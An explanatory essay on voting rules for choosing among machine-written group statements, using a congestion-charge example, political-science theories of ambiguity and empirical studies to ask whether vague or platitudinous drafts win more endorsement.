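# Participant voting and proportional representation in choosing among machine-written group statements

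## What is being voted on, and why might the winner say little?

A machine-written group statement is a short text that a language model writes to express a group's views. The model usually writes several drafts, and a vote decides which one the group adopts. The group's members may vote themselves, or a second model may predict their votes. The best-known system, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, gives each group a single statement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) studied it with 5,734 participants. Other systems give a group several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) condensed the opinions of 100 US residents on abortion into five.

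The mathematical study of voting has mostly dealt with candidates who are listed before anyone votes. Flanigan and Volić (2026) point out in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* that in deliberation the alternatives instead emerge during the process, so a method has to search for proposals and collect preferences over them at the same time. Winning therefore means only that a statement beat the other drafts, which may be a small and lopsided sample of what the group could have said.

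### From opinions to a group statement

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) find that both systems follow much the same sequence. Participants first write out their opinions, privately and in their own words. A generator, meaning the language model together with its prompt and training, turns those opinions into candidate statements. Participants can then rate how much they endorse each candidate, but reading takes time and a model can write dozens of drafts. Designers therefore often use a reward model, which uses what a participant said earlier to predict how much that person would endorse each statement. Finally, a voting rule turns the ratings or predictions into a result. The Habermas Machine adds a vote by the participants on a few finalists and then invites written criticism of the winner, which feeds a second round.

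The judgements form a table with one row for each person and one column for each statement, which Revel and Pénigaud call a "will matrix". Older platforms such as Pol.is, a website for public consultations, also have such a table. Participants there write short statements and vote on one another's, but most people vote on only a few, so the table has many gaps. With language models, the generator writes the statements and the reward model may supply the judgements, so a participant's only direct contribution may be the opinion they gave at the start.

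*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes two uses of AI by who writes the statements. It argues that software that finds consensus among positions people wrote themselves supports their deliberation, while software that generates the consensus statement risks replacing it. This distinction matters for who controls the wording. It is less useful for judging how much substance a statement has, since a participant on Pol.is can submit a platitude as easily as a model can generate one.

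Theorists model the machine as answering two kinds of query. It answers a generative query by writing a new statement, and a discriminative query by reporting how a person judges a given statement. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) treats the generative query as a random draw from whatever the generator tends to write. Fish and colleagues define a more demanding version, which takes a set of people and a number *r* and should return the statement that makes the *r*-th most satisfied person as satisfied as possible. If *r* is 1, the statement only has to delight one person. If *r* equals the size of the set, the query maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied member, and Fish and colleagues describe the result as a lowest common denominator. Drafting can therefore push towards agreement before anybody votes.

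### Ten residents and a congestion charge

A hypothetical example will help in comparing the rules. Ten residents of a city are considering a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre. Each resident rates the same four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Residents | A: a £10 charge that funds buses | B: no charge and more park-and-ride | C: a one-year £5 trial with exemptions | P: "transport should be fair to everyone" |
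|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who want the charge | 7 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Four who oppose it | 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Two who prefer a trial | 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

Statements A and B divide the group sharply. Two people are enthusiastic about C, the trial, while four like it nearly as much as their favourite and four are neutral. Everyone gives P a 5, so it is nobody's first or last choice. That uniform 5 is an assumption in the example, and experiments would be needed to show whether real people rate such statements this way.

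The ratings also depend on the question asked. The residents here report how far they agree. Fish and colleagues instead asked their participants "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?", with seven possible answers from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". A resident could agree with P but find that it captures little of her view of the congestion charge, and she would then probably rate it lower on the second question than on the first.

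### Ballots, single winners and slates

A voting rule uses only what voters put on their ballots, which come in three main forms. On a cardinal ballot, which gives each statement a score, one of the four residents who oppose the charge writes B 7, P 5, C 4, A 1. On a ranked ballot, she lists the statements in order as B, P, C, A. This ballot doesn't show that she only slightly prefers P to C but strongly prefers C to A. On an approval ballot, she accepts or rejects each statement, and the outcome depends on her cutoff. If she accepts everything she rates 5 or higher, she approves B and P. If she also accepts a neutral 4, she approves C as well.

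Cardinal ballots carry the most information, but the Habermas Machine converts its reward model's predicted scores into rankings before counting them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* A predecessor of the system combined scores in several ways, from weighing everyone's preferences equally to considering only the most dissatisfied participant. Any such method has to assume that one person's 6 is comparable to another person's 6, which is questionable, and it may reward people who exaggerate. The rankings, however, don't show whether a preference is mild or passionate.

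Choosing a ballot format does not determine the winner either, because the result also depends on how the votes are counted. Flanigan and Volić give an example in which eleven voters rank four candidates and three familiar counting methods elect three different people. One candidate beats each of the others in head-to-head majority votes, another gets the most points when higher ranks earn more points, and a third wins when the candidate with the fewest first-place votes is repeatedly eliminated.

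A voting rule may elect one statement or a slate, a set of several statements that together represent a population. A single winner has to represent all ten residents, so it must contain whatever common ground they have. Chooi and colleagues note that a slate can give guarantees to minority groups without finding common ground within any one statement. A slate of two could include both A and B, which would show the city council where its residents disagree without resolving the disagreement. An uninformative statement does harm either way, because it takes up the only place or one of a few.

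### Vague, ambiguous, general and empty

People use several words inconsistently to describe statements that say too little. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* that researchers discuss much the same property as "ambiguity", "vagueness", "specificity" or "concreteness". At least four things are worth distinguishing.

- A vague statement has a blurred edge. "The charge should be modest" leaves a single reader unsure whether £5 qualifies.
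- An ambiguous statement leads readers to different answers. "Residents should be exempt" covers people who live inside the charging zone, or else everyone who lives in the city. Two readers may each be certain and still disagree about a driver from the suburbs.
- A general statement covers many cases at once, and it can be perfectly definite. "Every vehicle that enters the centre on a weekday should pay £10" goes into no detail about vehicles or journeys, yet it decides each case.
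- An empty statement takes no position. "The congestion charge is an issue on which residents feel strongly" is true and gives the council nothing to do.

Language models do write empty statements. In tests before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues saw drafts such as "Abortion is a sensitive and controversial topic that evokes strong emotions and differing opinions". They built a filter to catch texts that expressed no opinion, but it flagged none of the drafts in the main experiment.

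Dong and colleagues measure a policy's ambiguity by how much readers disagree about what it implies in concrete cases. They show each reader the policy and a case, then ask whether the policy permits what the case describes and whether it prohibits it. A reader who says it only permits it counts as 1, a reader who says it only prohibits it counts as 0, and a reader who says it does neither, because the policy does not address the case, counts as 0.5. If *m* is the average over all readers, the disagreement on that case is 4*m*(1 − *m*). Suppose ten people read "residents should be exempt", and five think it permits a suburban driver to enter free while five think it prohibits this. Then *m* is 0.5 and the disagreement is 1, the maximum. If they split nine to one, the disagreement is 0.36. The policy's ambiguity is the average disagreement over all cases, so it is relative to those readers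 and those cases.

The score combines individual readers' indecision with disagreement between readers, so it can rate a vague statement as highly as an ambiguous one. If every reader says that an empty statement neither permits nor prohibits anything, each counts as 0.5 and the score is 1. But if every reader takes the statement's silence as permission, the score is 0, so a low score doesn't prove that a statement has content.

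A platitude is a statement nearly everyone can accept because it rules out almost nothing in dispute. P is a platitude because both supporters and opponents of the charge can accept it without giving anything up. Supporters can hold that fairness obliges drivers to help pay for the buses, and opponents can hold that fairness forbids charging people who have no other way to get to work. Dong and colleagues wrote a set of campus speech policies that ranged from platitudes about a "welcoming environment", at the ambiguous end, to rules modelled on the legal test for incitement. But whether a sentence is a platitude depends on the dispute. In a city where some residents openly wanted a transport system for taxpayers only, P would exclude their position and so would have some content.

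C is a concrete compromise. It rules out both the £10 charge and having no charge, and a driver without an exemption knows what she will pay during the trial. It is still ambiguous about who gets the exemptions, but unlike P, it settles a good part of what the residents were arguing about.

*On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) offers a formal way to exclude platitudes. It treats each side's position as a set of statements and defines a middle ground by five conditions. The middle ground must make sense and be non-trivial. If the sides do not contradict each other, it is everything they said. Each statement in it must be consistent with every statement from every side, and at least one side's position must call for it. It must also be as strong as the other conditions allow. P fails mainly on this last condition, because nobody objected to more park-and-ride and a statement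 that stops at "fair to everyone" leaves it out. But the definition also excludes C, because a £5 charge contradicts "no charge". A middle ground contains what the sides can already accept together, whereas a compromise requires each side to accept something it did not want, and a group may reasonably look for either.

### Endorsement as a stand-in for common ground

Organisers of these processes want to find common ground, but they can measure only endorsement. Chooi and colleagues observe that systems like the Habermas Machine use a voting rule to choose among statements, although nobody has properly defined what it would mean for that rule to find common ground. Endorsement serves as a proxy, and a proxy can fail when a process optimises for it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the adage that a measure stops being a good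 measure once it becomes a target. They distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage, and they prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal diverge greatly. Endorsement and common ground diverge in the case of a platitude, which earns moderate endorsement from everyone and resolves nothing. If the generator, the reward model and the voting rule all favour agreement, each step gives a platitude another chance to displace a draft that says more. Average ratings could then rise from round to round while the residents remain as divided over the charge as they were at the start.

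Critics of AI mediation reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several who share the complaint that endorsement alone is too limited a measure of good deliberation, since participants also need to be able to trace, contest and reshape the way a system represents them. One of these critics, Volpe, also objects to the goal of consensus, arguing that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the machine is named, never held that deliberation should be organised to produce it. Revel and Pénigaud raise a problem even for people who do want consensus. In their view, a collective will does not exist apart from the procedures that represent it, so there is no independent standard against which to check a winning statement. A vote can show that ten people accept a sentence, but to find out whether they have agreed on anything,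 someone has to apply it to the disputed cases and see what it settles.

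## Why would a weaker statement win more agreement?

One way to find out what a statement settles is to list the policies it permits. A statement is logically weaker than another if it permits everything the other permits and more. "The charge should be between £0 and £10" is therefore weaker than "the charge should be £5", which permits only one policy. The weakest statement is a tautology, such as "the city should either charge drivers or not charge them", which permits every policy. Some pairs of statements can't be ranked this way. Neither "the charge should be £0" nor "the charge should be £5" is weaker than the other, because each permits a charge the other forbids.

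Weakening a statement removes things that people might object to, but also assurances that they might want, so it doesn't always win support. Which effect matters more depends on what a person requires before she endorses a statement.

### Hopeful and guarded readers

Suppose that people read hopefully, so that a person endorses any statement that does not exclude her favourite policy. A weaker statement permits every policy the original did, so weakening a statement keeps all its supporters and may add new ones. Everyone endorses a tautology, because it excludes no policy.

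Now suppose that people read guardedly, so that a person endorses a statement only if she could accept every policy it permits. Someone who can accept everything in a wide range can also accept everything in a narrower part of it, but a person who accepts the narrow part may find something intolerable in the rest. Weakening can then only lose supporters or leave their number unchanged. A tautology gets support only from people who could live with any outcome. (Contradictions need to be left out here, because a statement that permits nothing gives a guarded reader nothing to reject.)

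A smaller version of the congestion charge example shows how much these results can differ. The possible charges are £0, £5 and £10. Three people have ideal charges of £10, £0 and £5, and each can accept any charge within £5 of their ideal.

| Statement | Charges it permits | Support from hopeful readers | Support from guarded readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "£5" | £5 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| "At least £5" | £5, £10 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
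| "Between £0 and £10" | £0, £5, £10 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

If all three people read hopefully, they all endorse the widest range, and only the person who wants £5 endorses "£5". If all three read guardedly, they all endorse "£5" because it is close enough to each person's ideal. Only the person who wants £5 then endorses the range, because the other two each find one end of it unacceptable. She endorses both statements either way, so the result depends on the other two. If one of them reads hopefully and the other guardedly, each statement gets two votes.

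People might also be hopeful but flexible, and endorse a statement as long as it permits at least one policy they can accept. Again, weakening the statement can't reduce support. But in this example "£5" already has all three votes, so widening it wins no more votes. A drafter has less reason to be vague when the group's members have some room for compromise.

This reasoning assumes that readers agree on which policies a statement permits, but with an ambiguous statement they do not. The person who wants £10 may think that "the charge should be fair" permits only £10, while the person who wants £0 may think it permits only £0. Both could endorse it even as guarded readers, although both would reject an openly stated range from £0 to £10. Ambiguity can therefore attract votes that an openly weak statement would lose. Dong and colleagues expected ambiguity to help people agree by postponing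 their disputes, but they found no such relationship in two large public discussions.

### A vague position as a lottery

Hopeful readers act as if they will get the best policy a statement permits, and guarded readers the worst. Many people presumably expect something in between. Political scientists have studied this case since the 1970s to explain why candidates are so often unclear about what they would do.

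Shepsle (1972), in *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, represented a clear candidate as a point on a line of policies and an ambiguous candidate as a lottery over several points. Voters know the probabilities and choose the candidate who gives them the higher expected utility. Jensen (2007), in *Projection Effects and Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, summarises the main result. Suppose an incumbent has a definite position at the median, with half the voters on either side. A challenger can win with a lottery whose average is the median if a majority of voters are risk-seeking over a range that includes the median.

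In the three-person example, the winning statement depends on the voters' attitudes to risk. Suppose the vague statement has an even chance of meaning £0 or £10, and the alternative is a definite £5. For the person who wants £10, the definite statement misses by £5, while the vague one misses by either nothing or £10. If the harm to her grows with the square of the miss, the definite statement does 25 units of harm and the vague one does 50 on average, so she is risk-averse and votes for £5. If the harm grows with the square root, the first few pounds of a miss hurt the most. The definite statement then does about 2.2 units of harm and the vague one about 1.6 on average, so she is risk-seeking and votes for the vague statement. The person who wants £0 faces the same possible misses and votes the same way, while the person who wants £5 always votes for £5. The definite statement therefore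 wins by three votes to none among risk-averse voters, and the vague one wins by two to one among risk-seeking voters.

Shepsle's condition is demanding. Callander and Wilson (2008), in *Context-dependent voting and political ambiguity*, cite several studies that found voters to be somewhat risk-averse on average. If they are, Shepsle's theory predicts that clear candidates will win, and it does not explain why real candidates are ambiguous.

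Even a lottery that beats the median position can lose to another option. Jensen reports that Zeckhauser and Fishburn proved that a lottery can never be a Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Among the risk-seeking voters above, for example, a lottery with a 42% chance of £0, a 10% chance of £5 and a 48% chance of £10 would defeat the even gamble by two votes to one. The person who wants £10 likes that £10 is slightly more likely than £0, and the person who wants £5 likes having a small chance of getting it. But when a group chooses among a handful of drafts, a vague one can still win because the draft that would defeat it may not be on the list.

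Callander and Wilson explain how risk-averse voters could favour ambiguity. In their theory, a voter first judges a candidate alone, then raises or lowers that judgement by comparing the candidate with the rival. The comparison is relative, so a gap of £5 matters more when one option is very close to the voter's ideal than when both are far away. In one of their formulas, an option's bonus is the rival's distance from the ideal divided by the sum of the two distances, minus one half. For the person who wants £10, if the vague statement turns out to mean £10, its bonus over £5 is 5/5 − 1/2, or one half. If it turns out to mean £0, its penalty is 5/15 − 1/2, or minus one sixth. The average is a bonus of one sixth. If these comparisons matter enough to her, they can outweigh her aversion to risk.

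People who prefer ambiguity do not necessarily benefit from it. In Callander and Wilson's model, two candidates compete for such voters by offering ambiguous platforms, and the voters end up worse off than if both candidates had to be clear. The result is theoretical and depends on voters being strongly influenced by comparisons, but it undermines the inference that a vague statement must be good for a group because its members chose it.

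Jensen's own model relies on a different psychological effect, projection. A voter who likes a candidate for reasons unrelated to policy assumes that a vague position is close to her own, while a voter who dislikes the candidate assumes that it is far away. Even though all the voters in the model are risk-averse, a candidate can beat a rival at the median by being vague if at least a small group likes her and nobody dislikes her. Jensen acknowledges that the evidence for projection is weak. A review he cites concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated it convincingly, since people may instead like candidates because they agree with them. It is also unclear how much projection would matter for anonymous drafts, which have no candidate for readers to like. Readers' feelings about the organisers or about AI might have a similar effect, but they would probably apply equally to every draft.

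Some motives for political ambiguity do not depend on voters' tastes. Glazer (1990), in *The Strategy of Candidate Ambiguity*, shows that candidates who are unsure what the median voter wants may avoid specifying a position for fear of choosing an unpopular one. A similar incentive could arise when developers train a language model to win endorsement from groups whose opinions it can predict only roughly, since a vague draft is less likely to be badly wrong about any of them. Jensen also describes models in which politicians stay vague because they value a free hand once in office. A vague group statement gives that freedom to the officials who later apply it, rather than to the language model that wrote it.

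### Leaving out what divides people

Page (1976), in *The Theory of Political Ambiguity*, doubted that lotteries explain much of what politicians do. He argued that Shepsle's predictions were not strong, that voters might not be risk-seeking, and that experiments gave little support to the idea that people maximise expected utility. Jensen also cites Page's objection that candidates don't express their positions in a form that voters could easily turn into probabilities. Similarly, someone who reads "transport should be fair to everyone" has no obvious way to work out the chance that it means £10.

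In Page's alternative, emphasis allocation theory, a candidate chooses which issues to stress and stays vague about the rest. Voters score the candidate's stand on each issue, then average the scores, weighting each by the emphasis the issue receives. Stressing peace, prosperity and honesty in government draws attention to goals that voters share and away from the specific policies that divide them.

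Suppose one draft for the congestion charge group gives equal emphasis to reliable buses and a £10 charge. Everyone scores reliable buses at 3, while supporters of the charge score it at 2 and opponents score it at −4. The draft therefore averages 2.5 among supporters and −0.5 among opponents. A second draft that mentions only the buses scores 3 with everyone, so even supporters of the charge prefer it.

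That result depends on how strongly the supporters feel. If they scored the charge at 5, the mixed draft would average 4 among them and they would vote for it, so the outcome would depend on which side had more voters. Page notes that putting all the emphasis on the shared issue beats giving any to a single position on the divisive one, whatever voters think of risk. In his theory, a platitude can win support as well as avoid objection, because readers may like the agreeable things it mentions.

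Page's argument assumes that the candidate controls the agenda, though he recognised that candidates generally do not and have to give at least some emphasis to divisive issues. A question about a specific policy constrains a group statement in a similar way. If participants were asked "should the city introduce a congestion charge?", they are likely to notice a draft that discusses only buses. The mechanism should work better with a broad question such as "how should transport in the city improve?", because a draft can then leave out the charge without seeming evasive.

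### Agreement without full agreement

A statement can say less without being evasive. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the title phrase for cases in which people agree on something without agreeing on everything that would justify it or follow from it. He is mainly concerned with agreement on results. Participants in a legal dispute may agree on how to decide a case, and on a fairly narrow explanation for the decision, while disagreeing about fundamental principles. He considers such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people with deep differences to show one another respect.

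People may support the same group statement for different reasons. One resident may support a £5 charge on drivers because she wants cleaner air, and another because he wants his deliveries to arrive on time. Adding "because drivers ought to pay for the pollution they cause" makes the statement logically stronger, but may lose the second resident's support. Removing that reason weakens the statement but leaves the policy just as definite, since every driver still pays £5. A test for platitudes therefore has to consider which part of a statement has become weaker.

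Leaving reasons out makes a statement less useful for later decisions. When the council has to decide whether electric cars should pay, a statement that mentioned pollution would suggest exempting them, and one that mentioned traffic would suggest charging them. A statement that gives only the amount offers no guidance, because the residents have agreed only on the current case.

Sunstein observes that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Residents who cannot agree on what fairness requires of drivers may still agree on a £5 trial, so a generator that produces only ever broader drafts could miss agreement that a more specific draft would win. The comparison with law is limited, however, because a court has to decide the case before it, whereas a group can adopt a statement that decides nothing.

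Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also defends agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech or equality under the law. He regards these as crucial to making constitutions, because people who disagree about what is good and right can still accept them. Like platitudes, they leave a great deal open, but legislatures and courts normally decide what a constitution's general terms mean in particular cases. "Transport should be fair to everyone" could play a comparable role if some body had a duty to apply it and residents could challenge the result, but nobody has that duty if the process ends with the statement.

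### When to leave a question open

*Deciding not to Decide*, an article on constitutional design, describes two ways for constitution drafters to put off a decision. They can choose vague wording or write a clause that explicitly leaves the matter to future legislators. For the congestion charge, the residents could agree that "the charge should be reasonable", or that "the council should set a charge of up to £10 after a public hearing". The second wording still leaves the amount open, but it specifies who will choose it, how, and within what limit. Counting the policies each wording permits would miss most of this difference.

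Deferral is most useful when something relevant will change in the meantime. A one-year trial postpones the permanent decision, but it also produces evidence about traffic and bus use that could change people's minds. Dong and colleagues note that flexible wording lets legal rules adapt to technological and social changes that nobody could have specified in advance, and lets judges and agencies fit general principles to varied cases. Flexible wording can also help parties who share a broad goal compromise before they have worked out the details. The residents would need to share such a goal, beyond accepting the same word. If they all want less traffic and disagree only about the amount of the charge, later discussion can start from that goal.

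Delay can also have political uses. Dixon and Issacharoff (2016), in *Living to Fight Another Day*, found that courts in some of the most successful systems of constitutional review, including those of Germany, India, Colombia and Indonesia, have used various forms of deferral, partly to secure the legal and political conditions that judicial review needs to work. They also warn that deferral has its own preconditions and sometimes only postpones an inevitable conflict. A dispute over whether the city may charge drivers at all is a plausible example. If the two sides disagree on principle and expect no new evidence, a vague statement leaves them to have the same argument later.

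Waiting can also favour one side. If the city has no congestion charge today, a statement that settles nothing leaves opponents with the policy they wanted, although both sides appear to have given equal ground. If the council may act on the statement as it sees fit, whoever controls the council has the advantage. Dong and colleagues make the related point that excessive ambiguity in law leaves citizens unsure which rules they must follow and gives officials more scope to enforce them selectively.

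The risk is greatest when a vote on unclear wording is supposed to authorise something large. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, the proposal for sovereignty failed by barely a percentage point. Dong and colleagues observe that the question's wording left doubt about what a Yes vote would have mandated. A narrow Yes could have left the winning side arguing over what the vote had authorised. Canada later passed the Clarity Act, which lets the House of Commons judge whether a proposed referendum question is clear enough before the vote.

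## Do people in fact endorse vaguer statements more?

In theory, vaguer wording can win over hopeful readers or put off guarded ones. Two kinds of evidence help show which happens in practice. Dong and colleagues measured the ambiguity of statements from real public discussions and compared it with the support they received. Political scientists have run experiments in which people choose between clear and vague politicians.

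### A score for ambiguity

Dong and colleagues' measure, DELTA ("Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity"), gives a policy a higher score the more raters disagree about how it applies. Suppose ten raters apply "residents should be exempt" to a student who rents a room inside the charging zone during term. Six say the policy permits her to drive in free (scored 1), two say it prohibits this (scored 0), and two say it does neither (scored 0.5). The mean judgment *x* is then 0.7, and the disagreement is 4*x*(1 − *x*) = 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84.

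The formula is based on the probability that two randomly chosen raters would give conflicting yes-or-no verdicts if undecided raters tossed a coin. That probability is 2*x*(1 − *x*), or 0.42 in this case. Doubling it to 0.84 puts it on a scale from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for an even split. Of the 0.84, 0.20 comes from raters' indecision and 0.64 from differences between raters. If the disagreement on a second case were 0.36, the policy's average score would be 0.60.

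Scoring 20 policies on 20 cases with 30 raters per policy requires 24,000 of these judgments, because each rater answers two questions about every case. Collecting that many from people takes a lot of work, so Dong and colleagues built a version that language models can run. GPT-5 receives two policies and, to bring out their differences, writes realistic cases that comply with one and violate the other. It also invents pairs of raters with opposed interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and describes each in a few sentences. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answers yes or no as each rater might.

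Dong and colleagues turned off the cheaper model's step-by-step reasoning, partly because reasoning tends to reduce the spread of answers. The amount of simulated disagreement therefore depends on the model's settings, so scores from different settings can't be compared.

### How well simulated raters match people

To check the simulated scores, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on speech. Some were close to platitudes, such as "The university affirms its commitment to truth." They also took 20 cases from real campus controversies, including one about a professor who hung a pro-police flag on his office door. Thirty US adults, with equal numbers of Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each policy. The researchers asked them to apply the policy as written, like a referee, and to set aside their own opinion of the speech.

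The human and simulated scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.48, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Dong and colleagues call this moderate, but it was much stronger than the correlations for the alternatives they tried, which included a dictionary of how concrete each word is and direct ratings of ambiguity by language models.

Dong and colleagues' confidence intervals account for variation among the human raters, but not for the choice of policies. With only 20 policies, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.76, so the true match could be anywhere from negligible to strong. They also tested only one domain.

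A second test used policies that sound vaguer or clearer than they are. Dong and colleagues based it on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, and imagined two groups who interpret certain terms differently. Ten policies used loose, rhetorical language but referred to something both groups agreed on. Ten others sounded precise but depended on a disputed term.

Statements about the congestion charge could form similar pairs. "No driver should ever be ambushed by the cost of a journey" sounds loose, but supporters and opponents could probably agree on whether a scheme announces its prices in advance. "Essential journeys must be exempt" sounds like a firm rule, but they might disagree about whether the school run is essential.

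DELTA correctly ranked the ten agreed policies as the least ambiguous. Language models that rated the wording directly produced almost the reverse order, even when prompted to consider how people with different values would apply each policy. This is a good reason not to simply ask a model whether a draft is vague. But Dong and colleagues designed the test to expose the weakness of direct ratings, and they wrote an interpretation of the disputed terms into each simulated rater's description. The result therefore shows that DELTA can detect a disagreement its raters already have, but not that simulated raters would discover one nobody had anticipated.

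### Support in public consultations

Dong and colleagues then tested whether ambiguous statements attract support across opposing groups. They used four conversations from the consultation website Pol.is, one about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three from Austria's citizens' assembly on climate policy. Pol.is sorts participants into two opinion groups based on their voting patterns. The researchers gave each statement a bridging score, which they defined as the lower of the two groups' agreement rates, so it is high only when both groups support the statement. A statement with 60% support in both groups therefore scores higher than one with 90% in one group and 30% in the other.

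| Conversation | Statements compared | Relationship between ambiguity and bridging |
|---|---|---|
| Uber in Taiwan | 63 | Close to zero |
| Production and consumption in Austria | 126 | Close to zero |
| Housing in Austria | 91 | No stable relationship |
| Energy in Austria | 133 | Negative |

The table counts only statements to which at least 20% of each group responded. Dong and colleagues also tried thresholds from 0% to 90% and found no stable positive relationship in any conversation. In the energy conversation, the correlation was negative at every threshold and statistically distinguishable from zero at thresholds between 10% and 40%, where it ranged from −0.14 to −0.30. They consider this merely suggestive, since it appeared in only one of the four conversations.

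One explanation they offer is that a statement may need to answer the question thoughtfully to win support from both groups, while an ambiguous one reassures neither side about what would happen in practice, which is how guarded readers would respond. The calculation was also fairly lenient towards vague statements because it ignored participants who passed, so a statement's score would not have fallen if its vagueness left many people unable to decide.

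The absence of a positive relationship is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the measure is noisy. Nobody checked the simulated scores for these conversations against human raters. If they match human judgments about as well as in the speech test, and their errors are unrelated to support, a true correlation of 0.4 between ambiguity and support would appear as about 0.2, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 63 statements. Translation may add further errors, because the participants voted on statements in Chinese or German, while the simulated raters judged English translations by GPT-5.

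The data are also observational, so other differences between statements could hide or exaggerate an effect. Ambiguity will look more helpful than it is if extreme statements are both clear and unpopular, and less helpful than it is if long statements are both clearer and more persuasive. Dong and colleagues did not adjust for statement length or extreme rhetoric.

Another problem is that platitudes can get low DELTA scores. For these conversations, the simulated raters judged whether a proposal was compatible with a statement's principles or contradicted them. If they all judged every proposal compatible with fairness, "transport should be fair to everyone" would score 0. A lack of correlation between ambiguity and support therefore doesn't show how much support the emptiest statements got.

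### Enthusiasm for the Habermas Machine's statements

The Habermas Machine is a closer comparison because a language model wrote its statements for particular groups. Dong and colleagues used data from a 2023 UK experiment in which groups of four or five discussed questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage. They scored 612 winning statements on eight questions for ambiguity and ranked them within each question. They then looked at 1,706 ratings from the 203 discussions that began with at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposal.

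More ambiguous statements received clearly fewer "strongly agree" ratings. "Slightly agree" and neutral ratings together rose by a similar amount. Disagreement hardly changed, though it should have fallen if ambiguity had won over opponents. Dong and colleagues conclude that ambiguity made existing supporters less enthusiastic. However, their analysis pools all participants' ratings, so it doesn't establish whose enthusiasm declined.

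Division within groups may explain part of the pattern by causing both the ambiguity and the low ratings. A language model probably has more difficulty writing a definite statement for a deeply divided group, and such a group may be unenthusiastic about any statement. Restricting the analysis to groups with members on both sides helps, but those groups can still differ greatly in how divided they are. A better test would compare the drafts that a single group rated, because the same people would be judging several statements on the same question. The Habermas Machine's data include those ratings, but Dong and colleagues scored only the winning drafts.

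Studying winners also narrows the range of statements. The system had already selected drafts for high predicted endorsement, and the groups then ranked the winners above the other drafts. Drafts that were too blunt or too empty to be popular may have been eliminated. Ranking the winners from least to most ambiguous also hides how much they differ, because even nearly identical statements can be ranked. If few people disagreed with the winners, ambiguity could not have reduced disagreement much.

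### Experiments with vague politicians

Experiments can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning who sees vague wording. *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) surveyed 1,001 US adults about government services. Participants chose their own position on a seven-point scale, from a large increase to a large decrease, and then chose between pairs of politicians. One politician took a single position, while the other left three neighbouring positions open, for instance by promising to increase services without saying how much.

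Voters' choices depended far more on how close a politician's position was to their own than on how precise it was. Among voters who saw no party labels, 12% chose the vague politician when the midpoint of that politician's range was two points further from their own position than the precise politician's position was, and 89% did when it was two points closer. When the two politicians were equally close, 48% of voters who saw no party labels chose the vague one, compared with 56% of those who saw labels.

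Tomz and Van Houweling also compared how the same people voted when a politician was precise and when an otherwise identical one was vague. Vagueness increased support by 0.8 percentage points without party labels and 2.1 points with them, but both gains were within the margin of error.

The average for ties combines arrangements with different results. In some ties, the precise politician stood exactly in the middle of the vague one's range, and without party labels, only 32% chose the vague politician. In others, the voter stood halfway between the two politicians, and 64% chose the vague one. A group comparing a charge of "£5" with one "between £0 and £10" faces the first arrangement, in which the vague politician did worse. But Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that people may have taken the description as a criticism of the vague politician, since vagueness was the only difference between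 the two.

Party loyalty explained some of the appeal of vagueness. People guessed that a vague politician from their own party was about a third of a point closer to their own position than the middle of the range was. They showed no clear bias about politicians without a party label. These results give some support to Jensen's idea that voters project their own views onto politicians they like.

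The evidence that risk-averse voters avoid vague politicians is weaker. In the original experiment, people who said they avoided risks were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose a vague politician without a party label. FORRT's *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records that Druckman and colleagues tested this claim with new data in 2019 and found no such relationship. The failed replication does not affect the main finding that vagueness has little average effect.

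A larger study supports that main finding. In *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, Tiemann (2025) ran similar experiments with 1,593 German voters, using an eleven-point left-right scale. When voters chose between a party with a precise position and one whose position covered three points, 49.5% chose the vaguer party. When the precise party was in the middle of the vaguer party's range, 51.4% did, so the strong dislike of vagueness in the equivalent American test did not reappear.

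Some of this apparent indifference may be due to inattention. Tiemann reports that even voters whose own position matched the precise party's chose the unclear party about half the time, although the unclear party was centred on the same point and could only be further from them. He suggests that voters who did this either made a mistake or used a rule unrelated to distance.

A range marked on a scale also differs from a vague sentence because it shows every possible position. Tiemann distinguishes risk, where voters know the possibilities and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. To create uncertainty, he described parties as having avoided clear positions or being internally divided, which made voters less likely to support them. Uncertainty seems the better comparison for a sentence like "Transport should be fair to everyone", which doesn't list its possible meanings.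 But as Tiemann recognises, voters may have been reacting to the evasiveness or infighting, and an anonymous draft has no history of either.

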